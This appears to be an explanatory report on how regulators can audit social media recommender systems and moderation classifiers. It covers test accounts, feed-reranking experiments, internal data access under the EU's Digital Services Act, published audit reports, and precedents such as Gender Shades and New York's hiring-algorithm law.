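After 11 November 2024, TikTok stepped up its bot detection and the researchers had to stop. A regulator with legal authority to use test accounts could ask a platform not to ban them. But the platform would then know which accounts belonged to the regulator and could show them a cleaner feed, so accepting the loss of some accounts is probably better.

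### Do artificial accounts behave like people?

Companies can object that real people don't use an app the way test accounts do. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched whatever came up for six days, while real users skip, search and return for years. Researchers acknowledge much of this. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, each simulated teenager had one interest, one location and a new account, and the main test lasted ten days. Real teenagers usually have several interests and a longer history.

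One response is to make the accounts behave less mechanically. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. They built 14 personas from US census data and a survey-based typology of political views. A language model played each persona, reading every post and deciding whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted anything, which limited their effect on real users.

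This design also separates the effects of who users are from the effects of how they behave. Each persona had 80 accounts, divided among a baseline and three variations, each of which changed only the stated age, the gender or the location. Averaged over all personas, these changes made almost no difference to the feed. For individual personas, the researchers found about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce. About half of those effects may be false alarms, and with roughly 20 accounts per variation, it is hard to tell which. Comparing X's two feeds gave clearer results. The algorithmic feed showed both left- and right-leaning users more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did, and it showed right-leaning users less left-leaning content.

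A language model running a test account can misrepresent the people it imitates. If it makes a conservative persona angrier than real conservatives are, X may show that account angrier posts in response. This error largely cancels out when auditors compare two accounts with the same persona, but not when they use an account's feed to describe what conservatives see.

Auditors can also model test accounts on real people. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 YouTube users, deliberately including many who watched far-right channels. For each user, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations according to simple rules,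 such as always playing the video marked "up next". The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

An auditor who only followed the recommendations might have found partisan videos and blamed YouTube, without knowing that the users would have chosen more partisan ones themselves. But YouTube's recommendations had probably influenced the users' real viewing histories too, so those histories don't reflect preference alone.

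The objection to artificial accounts is therefore strongest against claims about typical users. It is weaker against a finding of unequal treatment, because the Democratic and Republican accounts were artificial in the same way.

### Changing real users' feeds

Browser tools, such as the extension in Mozilla's test of YouTube's controls, avoid the problem of artificial behavior because real people use them. Researchers can also use them to change the feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, explains how an extension can intercept posts before they appear, send them to the researchers' server for reordering, and display the reordered feed without the platform's cooperation.

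*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, each applied to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One ranking added news from credible sources, and another moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down. Participants rated their feelings towards both parties' supporters on a scale from 0 to 100.

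Across the five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other side shrank by about 1.5 points compared with the control group. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction is equivalent to two and a half years of growth. But the effect on the researchers' broader index of hostility between the parties was very small, at 0.03 standard deviations. Participants spent about 20 seconds more a day on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit. They also reported slightly fewer good experiences, and their knowledge of the news did not improve.

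These results could help a regulator decide whether a remedy is proportionate. If a company said a less divisive feed would drive users away, it would have to explain why use of X went up. But the headline figures combine five rankings, and only two of them individually reduced hostility by a statistically significant amount. Also, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the extension could not change feeds in phone apps. More than 17,000 people installed it, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses.

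A narrower experiment can isolate one kind of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment with hostile partisan posts on X. It lasted ten days, the researchers made no changes in the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. When the researchers moved hostile posts down, participants felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than the control group did. When they added hostile posts, participants felt 2.5 points colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero, but the opposite result in the second test makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so few could have tailored their answers to what they thought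 the researchers wanted.

### From unequal feeds to an explanation

Outside tests can establish what a platform showed particular accounts and whether it treated two personas differently. To estimate how common a problem is among all users, a regulator also needs to know how many people resemble each persona. Suppose a test finds that dieting videos make up 7% of recommendations to teenage fitness fans and 5% of recommendations to other teenagers. The overall rate for teenagers is 5.2% if fitness fans receive 10% of the recommendations and 6.2% if they receive 60%. The platform can calculate fitness fans' share from its logs, but an outsider has to guess it or estimate it from a survey.

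The cause is even harder to establish. The extra dieting videos might come from the model that predicts watch time, a rule that promotes new creators, or a moderation classifier that fails to catch the videos. Each cause would require a different remedy, but the feeds might look the same in every case.

Test accounts also cannot show what the company knew. If TikTok's engineers had measured the partisan skew in June 2024 and left it, the recommendations would have looked the same as if they had never checked. But an outside result lets a regulator make a precise request. After the TikTok audit, for instance, a regulator could ask for the average watch time of the political videos in the sample, the changes made to the recommender between April and November 2024, and any internal tests of how the feed treated the two parties.

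## Access to a platform's internal systems and its limits

A regulator needs inside access to find out why an app recommends more extreme-dieting videos to teenage fitness fans than to other teenagers. Inside access means access to anything a user cannot see, from internal memos to the ranking model. The table divides it into six levels, each of which can settle a question that the levels above it in the table cannot.

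| Level of access | Question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | What did the company intend, and what did it know? |
| Logs and samples | What did the system do, and to how many people? |
| Results of the platform's own experiments | Which part of the system caused it? |
| Queries to the live model | What would the model do with a case the auditor invents? |
| Code and model weights | Does the system contain a rule that no query has triggered? |
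| Power to order a new experiment | What would happen if the company made a change it has never tried? |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, as opposed to the fixed weights that X gives to replies and likes.

Documents are the easiest to obtain. A memo might show that staff measured the dieting problem in June and decided not to fix it. Another useful document is the data protection impact assessment, which describes what personal data a system uses and why. An auditor can read it before deciding which data to request. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, considers in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry one out under data protection law.

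Under the same guidelines, a platform should stop collecting data to profile a user while that user has chosen a feed without profiling. A test account can show that the feed is no longer personalised, and the platform's policy can state that profiling has stopped, but an auditor has to check the logs to find out whether the platform is still updating the user's profile.

Auditors can rarely establish causes from logs alone. Teenage fitness fans who see many videos from new creators may also see many dieting videos, but the reason could be how long they watch rather than the platform's promotion of new creators. Suppose the company once ran an experiment that switched off this promotion for a randomly chosen 1% of users. Among those users, dieting videos fell from 7% to 6.8% of recommendations to teenage fitness fans and stayed at 5% for other teenagers. The promotion would then explain only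 a tenth of the two-point gap between the groups. Auditors should ask for a list of all experiments on the subject, because the company could otherwise supply only those with reassuring results.

Past experiments cover only the changes the company chose to try, and the logs may not contain two users with the same viewing history but different stated ages. An auditor who can query the model can test the effect of age directly by entering the same viewing history twice, changing only the stated age from 15 to 25, and comparing the predicted watch times for a dieting video.

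Queries can still miss rare exceptions. If the code exempts 200 large accounts from a safety filter, thousands of queries about ordinary accounts will not reveal the exemption, but an engineer could find it by reading the code. An auditor with the model weights could also rerun a model that the company has since replaced.

Access to a platform's internal systems does not show how people would react to a feed they have never had. A regulator considering whether to make a platform give less weight to watch time for minors would want to know whether teenagers would see fewer dieting videos or search for them instead. A randomised trial could answer this, but it would change what teenagers see, so it would need consent and an ethical review. The DSA gives the Commission no express power to order such a trial.

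A regulator should use the least intrusive level of access that lets it answer its question. For example, to count the lawful Bulgarian posts that a classifier removed, it needs logs and reviewers, and the source code would add little.

### Why X's published code explains so little

The Ada Lovelace Institute considers code audits useful for finding out what a system optimises, but notes that the system's effects are hard to see in the code. For example, X's published formula shows that its recommender ranks posts by predicted reactions, and the weights X released in August 2026 show how much each reaction counts. But the predictions come from a trained model and depend on what it has learned from users' past reactions.

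A toy model shows the problem. It predicts replies from two facts about a post:

chance of a reply = a × (1 if the post is about politics, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if the viewer follows the author, otherwise 0)

If a is 6% and b is 2% after training, a stranger's political post ranks above a friend's holiday photo. If the company retrains the model on another month's data and the values swap, the photo ranks first, even though the code hasn't changed.

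Real models contain too many learned numbers for anyone to read them as rules, so even an auditor who has the weights must run the model to see what it does. That requires realistic user histories, which are in the platform's logs. The auditor must also check that the company supplied the version it uses, for example by rerunning 1,000 past requests and comparing the new scores with those in the logs. If the scores match and the logs are genuine, the auditor has the right model for those requests.

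### Secrets, personal data and security

Competitors would pay a lot for a large platform's ranking model, so the company has a legitimate interest in protecting it. Auditors can reduce the risk of a leak by reading the code in a secure room, on computers without an internet connection, and taking out only notes that a second person has checked. This slows the work, because experts have to travel and cannot use all their own tools. It also means outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The regulator should run the room itself, since a company that ran it could see which files the auditors opened.

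Regulators should also check that information a platform calls confidential really is secret. X cited confidentiality when it restricted researchers' access to public data, but it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*).

Access to logs also raises a privacy problem, because they can reveal what somebody searched for or watched, and when. In a pseudonymised sample, random codes replace users' names, so an auditor can follow one person's feed over several months without knowing who it is. But the content of a post can still identify its author, for example if it describes a wedding in a small village. Deleting the text would prevent that, but reviewers could then no longer judge whether a post was hate speech.

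For questions about totals, the auditor can instead write a program, test it on artificial records, and have the platform run it on the real logs. The platform returns only the result, such as the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who received more than 20 dieting videos in a month. But the auditor cannot see the real records. If the logs count a video again each time the app reloads, the auditor would easily spot the error in the raw data but not in the total. A sensible compromise is to inspect a few hundred raw records in a secure room and run the program on the rest.

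Even totals can expose individuals. If an auditor requests a total for 1,000 users and then for 999 of them, the difference reveals the remaining user's data. The usual remedy is to block overlapping requests like these and results for very small groups, but this makes it harder to audit how a platform treats small minorities.

Access also creates security risks. Spammers who learned a classifier's exact threshold could stay just below it, and hackers could attack the auditor's computers instead of the platform's. The single intermediary that Wagner and Kuklis propose would reduce these risks. The regulator can also vet its auditors and record every file they open. But vetting takes time and excludes some experts, and mistakes in the analysis may go unnoticed when fewer people examine the evidence.

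### Distant servers, huge logs and changing models

Regulators often depend on data that a company holds in another country. Wagner and Kuklis write that large platforms can play countries off against each other, for example by threatening to move their headquarters. A European regulator can address its order to the platform's EU subsidiary or legal representative, and have auditors query the foreign servers remotely. Sending code to the data also avoids moving personal records across borders. But a European inspector cannot enter a data centre in California to check which records a program ran on, and the company may argue that foreign law forbids the disclosure.

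The volume of data makes complete copies impractical. X's software collects about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the feed. If 100 million people opened such a feed ten times a day, the system would produce up to 1.7 trillion post scores a day. At one kilobyte per score, one day's records would fill 1,700 one-terabyte disks. A random sample of one visit in a million would take up 1.7 gigabytes a day, so a year's sample would fit on one of those disks.

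Auditors who rely on a sample may miss rare faults. A fault that affected one visit in 100,000 would affect 10,000 visits a day, but this sample would include one of those visits only about every 100 days. The regulator should therefore take a larger sample of the groups it is most concerned about, such as minors.

Platforms delete many logs after a short time, partly to save storage and partly because data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. A retention order stops the deletion, but the company then keeps people's viewing histories for longer, perhaps including those of users who have closed their accounts, and a leak would expose more. An order that covers only a sample limits both the privacy risk and the storage cost.

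Logs alone do not preserve earlier versions of a changing system, so the regulator can require the company to save a snapshot of the model, its settings and the software needed to run it whenever the company makes a major change. Saving snapshots takes engineers' time, and a saved model may not run without the other services that supply its data. Freezing the live system during an audit would be simpler, but it would prevent the company from fixing security flaws or known harms.

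Auditors depend on the platform's engineers to explain its systems, and the engineers may give wrong explanations even when they are honest. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that engineers at large companies rarely know how every part of the platform works. Auditors can interview people from several teams separately and test their answers. For example, they could use a test account to like a video at 10:15, then check what the log recorded at that time. Hiring former platform engineers would make this faster, but these engineers may own shares in the company or hold a grudge against it.

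### Checking the platform's evidence

A platform may behave differently when it knows auditors are testing it. A permanent remote connection to the classifier makes unannounced tests easier, because auditors can use it on any day without an appointment. They should also send some of the same posts through ordinary test accounts, in case the connection leads to a better version of the classifier than the one users get.

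To check supplied logs, auditors can compare them with their own observations in three steps:

1. Run test accounts and record what the platform shows them.
2. Demand the logs for a much larger set of accounts that includes the test accounts.
3. Look up the recorded events in the logs, without telling the company which accounts were tests.

If a random 1% of events were missing from the logs, comparing the logs with 500 independent events from test accounts would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. This check would find nothing if the company had deleted only the kinds of events that the test accounts never encountered. It also requires more personal data than the audit itself, so an intermediary should hold the larger dataset and delete it after the comparison.

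Auditors should also check what each record contains, because counting posts alone would not reveal missing fields. When Bekavac and Mayer compared the official research interfaces with what their test accounts received, they also counted the fields attached to each post. Bekavac and Palmieri report that TikTok sent 186 fields to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers. Instagram sent 236 to the browser and 100 to researchers. Many of the missing fields concerned the platform's own decisions, such as labels showing that it had moderated a post or reduced its reach.

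### Meta's studies of the 2020 US election

Platforms can also grant internal access voluntarily. Meta let 17 academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that they recruited nearly 200,000 participants through an invitation in users' feeds. Meta could change the feeds in its own phone apps, which outside researchers using browser extensions cannot do.

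*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which some volunteers got a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change. Stroud and Tucker concluded in the University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that altering the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change people's attitudes. This does not rule out an effect over many years or from changing everyone's feed at once.

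The academics were independent in some respects. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company did not pay them, and they had the final say over their conclusions. But Meta held all the data and gave them only certain kinds, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*.

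Michael Wagner, a communications professor who observed the project, judged the research trustworthy but did not consider the arrangement a model for others. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he discusses his description of it as "independence by permission" and recalls that Meta's staff expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes him as saying that this could look like an attempt to make reassuring results the first big news. A regulator could prevent this by deciding the order of the papers and publishing the plan for every study in advance.

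A more serious problem is that the original paper did not account for temporary emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the experiment's control group, which was using the ordinary algorithmic feed.

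Suppose 5% of posts in the chronological feed are untrustworthy, compared with 4% in the algorithmic feed under normal conditions. If emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's figure to 3% and don't affect the chronological feed, the experiment would measure a two-point gap instead of the normal one-point gap. If the algorithmic feed's normal figure were 6% and the changes still cut it to 3%, the experiment would make that feed look safer than the chronological one, although it is normally more harmful.

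The random assignment still worked, so the result is a fair comparison with the algorithm Meta was running in those months, but it is not a finding about Facebook's algorithm in general. A complete list of ranking changes would have warned readers of this limit. Meta could have measured the effect of the changes by keeping a separate group on the old algorithm, but that group would have lacked the emergency protection.

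In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers the project the high point of research of its kind, but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate it. He therefore wants regulation to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects, instead of waiting for academics to do so. This would produce results sooner, but a regulator would still have to audit the companies' measurements.

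### The DSA's route for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to platform data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, describes two routes. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. Since late October 2025, they have also been able to apply to a national Digital Services Coordinator for internal data.

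Applicants for internal data must meet seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, publish their results free of charge, and show that they need the data they request.

The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on applications. If it approves one, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can then ask for changes, enter mediation or challenge the request in court, according to the Irish law firm Matheson's guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the regulator can also end access later if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

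Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and common topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access. Coordinators had still not approved any application in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Bruns's notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

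One early refusal shows how demanding the process is. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the researchers' request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for hard-to-reach public posts and internal records, such as reported content and the guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it did not meet five of the seven conditions.

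Some of the reasons were substantive, such as weak explanations of data security and of why the team needed data for its chosen period. One of the more bureaucratic reasons was that the team, whose members worked full time at universities, failed to prove its status as researchers because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. In Ireland, a refused applicant has 14 days to request a review under the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

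Strict checks are reasonable for data this sensitive, but the burden falls mostly on universities. According to Bruns, applicants must have a data management plan and a data protection impact assessment, comply with international security standards, and apply separately for each platform. Regulators could reduce the burden by approving a university's secure facilities once for several projects. Most designated platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most of the applications. Poor applications therefore delay good ones, as Goanta and Iamnitchi admit.

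Applicants also have to guess what records a platform holds. The DSA's rules require platforms to provide data catalogues, but Weller found the catalogues superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, adds that the rules never define "data", which lets companies reduce it to aggregated, anonymised sets they have chosen in advance. *Seeing in the dark* argues that researchers need "system-level data" about how a whole platform operates, as well as records of what its users do. One example is the results of platforms' own experiments, which researchers had asked for, according to Weller's talk.

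A regulator conducting its own audit does not need this route, because it can demand the records directly. It also should not rely on researchers to do the work for it. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team received its refusal almost 15 months after the first round of the Romanian election, and TikTok may have deleted some of the logs by then.

### The fine on X and its action plan

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For the first five months after the duty to provide this access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It told the Commission about only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X often took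 more than a month to reply to researchers but required them to answer its questions within two weeks.

The decision also clarified that platforms may not charge researchers for access to public data, or reject them merely because they work outside the EU or do not belong to an institution. They may not contractually forbid eligible researchers from scraping public pages either. X appealed on 20 February 2026 and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial", according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

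The German broadcaster DW reported in October 2025 that the Commission had preliminarily found Meta and TikTok were also failing in their duty to give researchers adequate access. Snurblog, the site where Bruns publishes his conference notes, reports that TikTok approved about three-quarters of applications, while X rejected about the same share. TikTok's high approval rate is less impressive because its research interface leaves out many fields.

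In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. X promised free access, faster screening of applications and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan, after which X must submit an independent audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national Digital Services Coordinators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the arrangements for the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

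X's promises are still vague on important points. X must provide "appropriate volumes of data", but Bekavac and Palmieri note that nobody has defined "appropriate". X could also remove the ban on scraping from its terms and still block researchers' software.

The audit could settle much of this if it tests the data as well as the application process. An auditor could record 10,000 public posts that X shows to test accounts, then request the same posts through the research interface. If the interface returned 9,500 of them but left out the labels marking posts whose reach X had reduced, researchers could study what people posted but not which posts X had restricted.

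## What the published report should contain

After testing a system, a regulator has to publish the result in a form that others can check. The report should state what the regulator tested and how, what it found, and how certain the findings are. It should include enough detail for a reader who distrusts both the regulator and the platform to find any mistakes.

| Part of the report | What goes wrong without it |
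|---|---|
| System and version | Readers apply the finding to software the company has since replaced |
| Dates | Nobody can tell whether an election or an emergency change to the feed affected the result |
| Audit criterion | "Failed" has no fixed meaning, and the regulator could have picked the limit after seeing the data |
| Method | Other experts cannot repeat the test |
| Sample | Readers may take a result for flagged posts as a result for all posts |
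| Results with uncertainty | A difference due to chance looks like a breach |
| Results by group and language | A good average hides a failure in Bulgarian |
| Evidence requested and refused | A duty that nobody could test looks like one the platform met |
| The platform's reply | Readers never learn which facts the company disputes |
| Remedy and retest date | Nobody has to show that anything has changed |

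Platforms' own risk reports leave out much of this. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examines what seven large services, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, published about risks to elections and public debate. The companies listed many countermeasures but gave no baseline figures or measurable outcomes. If a platform reports only that it labelled thousands of election posts, readers can't tell whether anyone saw fewer false claims. The first-round reports also varied too much in format for useful comparison. A regulator should therefore use one template for every platform and publish a baseline figure even where no limit applies yet.

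The template needs three possible verdicts: met, not met and not established. BDO's "negative" opinion on X was based on duties it had not tested, and a "not established" verdict would have made the opinion much clearer.

### A specimen entry

A regulator might publish the following entry on 15 November 2027 about the classifier that removes hate speech from comments on Larkfeed, an invented video platform.

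| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Hate-speech classifier for comments, version 4.2 |
| Period | Removals from 1 March to 31 May 2027 |
| Criterion | In each language, at most 5% of removed comments were permitted under Larkfeed's rules |
| Method | Two reviewers judged each comment independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The two agreed on 96% of comments (kappa 0.67) |
| Sample | 3,000 random removals in Bulgarian and 3,000 in English, with at most five per account |
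| Bulgarian result | 270 mistakes, or 9.0% (95% confidence interval 8.0–10.0%). **Not met** |
| English result | 120 mistakes, or 4.0% (3.3–4.7%). **Met** |
| Bulgarian result by subject | Comments mentioning Roma people: 96 mistakes in 480 removals, or 20% (16–24%). Other comments: 174 in 2,520, or 6.9% (5.9–7.9%) |
| Baseline | The classifier caught an estimated 63% of hate speech in Bulgarian (54–72%). No limit applies |
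| Evidence | Larkfeed supplied logs, model versions and reviewers' instructions. It refused to hand over its own accuracy tests in Bulgarian, calling them trade secrets. The regulator has ordered it to produce them |
| Reply | Larkfeed disputed 40 verdicts. The regulator changed 14, and the results include these changes. Larkfeed says it trained the classifier on few Bulgarian comments about Roma people |
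| Remedy | Larkfeed will retrain the classifier. Until then, human reviewers will check Bulgarian comments that mention Roma people before removal |
| Retest | On undisclosed days between May and August 2028 |

The breakdown by subject shows a problem that the overall Bulgarian figure would hide. The regulator does not need to collect data on users' ethnic origin, because the breakdown sorts comments by what they mention rather than by who wrote them. Fixing this problem alone would not bring Larkfeed within the limit. If it stopped wrongly removing comments about Roma people, 174 of its remaining 2,904 removals in the sample, or 6%, would still be mistakes.

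At the retest, the baseline would show whether Larkfeed had met the limit largely by removing less.

The full report should also include the reviewers' written protocol and the code for the calculations. Examples of mistaken removals help readers understand the numbers, but the regulator should paraphrase them, since anyone could search for an exact quotation and find its author. The regulator should publish a summary in Bulgarian as well as English. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) recommends a public register of audits that lay readers can understand, and a way to query or challenge a result.

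### Who should see what

Some of the evidence behind the Larkfeed entry would be harmful to publish. The regulator can divide it into three tiers.

| Tier | Contents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The entry, the protocol, the calculations, totals for groups large enough to protect privacy, and a list of what the regulator withheld | People need these to judge the finding and hold both sides to account |
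| Approved researchers | The sampled comments without names, each reviewer's verdict, and test items the regulator no longer uses | Outsiders can recheck the verdicts, but the comments may still identify people |
| Regulator alone | Removal thresholds, unfixed security flaws, live test items, the identities of test accounts, and raw logs | Release would help people evade the system, spoil future tests or expose users |

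Without the middle tier, nobody outside the regulator and the company could check the 6,000 verdicts. A researcher who reread 300 of the Bulgarian comments might find that reviewers had misunderstood a regional expression, which no one could detect from the published totals. Researchers would need secure facilities like those the DSA requires for internal data.

Most secrets also lose value over time. Once Larkfeed replaces version 4.2, that version's threshold is of little use to spammers. The regulator should therefore attach a reason and a review date to everything it withholds, and move the information to a more open tier when the reason no longer applies.

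### Redaction under the DSA

Article 42 of the DSA sets the publication rules for the yearly audits that platforms commission. A platform must publish the audit report, the documents that go with it, and information on any consultations it held for its risk assessment.

The platform may remove information if it considers that publication might:

- disclose confidential information about the company or its users
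- create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service
- undermine public security
- harm users

A platform that removes material from its published reports must send the complete versions to the European Commission and the national coordinator where it is based, and explain the removals to them. Article 42 does not require it to explain them to the public, so readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a security flaw or an embarrassing error rate. The Commission can compare the two versions and object, but by then the platform's version has already shaped the news coverage.

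When a regulator publishes its own audit, the company should have to justify each redaction it wants, and the regulator should decide on each one before publication. The regulator could replace each redacted passage with a short label, such as "removal threshold, withheld for security until the next version".

Article 42 does not cover audits that the Commission runs. The DSA requires the Commission to publish its decisions on breaches and fines, with regard for confidential information, but does not require it to publish tests that found no breach. Professional secrecy also limits what its officials may disclose. The board of national coordinators and the Commission publish a yearly report on systemic risks. According to *From First to Second Iteration*, the first edition lists the measures platforms use without assessing whether they work, and expressly declines to set benchmarks. An evaluation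 report would have to set benchmarks and assess whether the measures work.

### Confidentiality in Australia's new law

The September draft of Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act gives the eSafety Commissioner more control over what becomes public. Under the Department of Infrastructure's text, she could order a company to report on its service, including its performance against benchmarks she specifies, and publish the report or a summary. Each report would cover between six months and two years. The published version could not contain:

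- information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to give someone grounds to sue for breach of confidence
- personal information
- any other kind of information that rules made under the Act exclude

The first limit could cause problems if a platform's agreement with a moderation contractor requires both sides to keep error rates secret. If the contractor could plausibly sue over disclosure, the Commissioner would have to leave the figures out. The draft clause has no exception for information of strong public interest. The third limit is open-ended, so its effect depends on rules that a later government could tighten.

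These limits apply to reports the companies write. The draft separately lets the Commissioner publish her own reports and papers on online safety. That power seems a better basis for publishing a regulator-run audit, although general privacy and confidentiality law would still apply.

The regulator could also order a whole class of services to publish the same information, such as their automated moderation decisions or risk assessments. The risk assessments could be revealing, because Smalley reports that companies must flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. The order would specify in advance which kinds of information companies may leave out, whereas the DSA leaves the first decision to each platform.

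According to the Senate committee's November report, the House of Representatives amended the bill, so the limits in the final Act may not match the September wording.

### What publication did to face analysis software

The best-known evidence that publishing test results changes companies' behavior starts with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that classified people in photographs as male or female, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were far higher.

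Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

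The three named companies improved quickly, and all had lower error rates than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This does not prove that being named made them improve more than their rivals, although people often cite it as proof. The study has no 2017 figures for the newcomers, and Amazon might also have improved from an even worse start. The publicity still probably had some effect, since all three named companies released new versions soon after learning of the results.

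Part of the improvement may also be specific to the test, because the follow-up used the same photographs. In IBM's own earlier test of its new software, on a similar set of pictures, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. The outside retest therefore gave readers a reason to doubt the company's figure.

Platforms may respond less readily than vendors of face analysis software. A vendor could reduce its errors by training on more varied faces, and customers had a reason to prefer the more accurate product. A video platform that showed teenagers fewer dieting videos might lose viewing time and advertising revenue. Its users would also find it harder to leave than a vendor's customers would, because their friends and followers are there.

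### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 took publication further by making it compulsory. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to select staff have had to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

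If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but Local Law 144 lets the employer keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure.

Few employers published anything. Groves, who interviewed auditors and other experts, could identify only about 20 that had. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because it applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. One of Groves's interviewees blamed the narrow scope on heavy lobbying by large employment companies. The duty had also moved during drafting from the tools' vendors to the employers using them.

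In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, since a rejected applicant may never learn that software screened her application.

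Groves found that the law did establish a standard audit test and lead some companies to adopt broader safeguards. One interviewee called it "the first pancake", meaning that a first attempt is usually poor but improves later ones.

New York produced too few published results to show much about how companies react to bad ones, but its experience suggests that a duty to publish needs an authority that checks who has complied. The DSA avoids part of this problem because the Commission publishes a list of designated services, so a missing report is easy to notice. A regulator's register could go further by listing every system due for an audit, including those without a result yet.

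### How the US government compares face recognition software

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers cannot see. NIST then publishes the results and names the developers. The main tests now run continuously, so a developer can submit a new version and readers can compare it with the old one.

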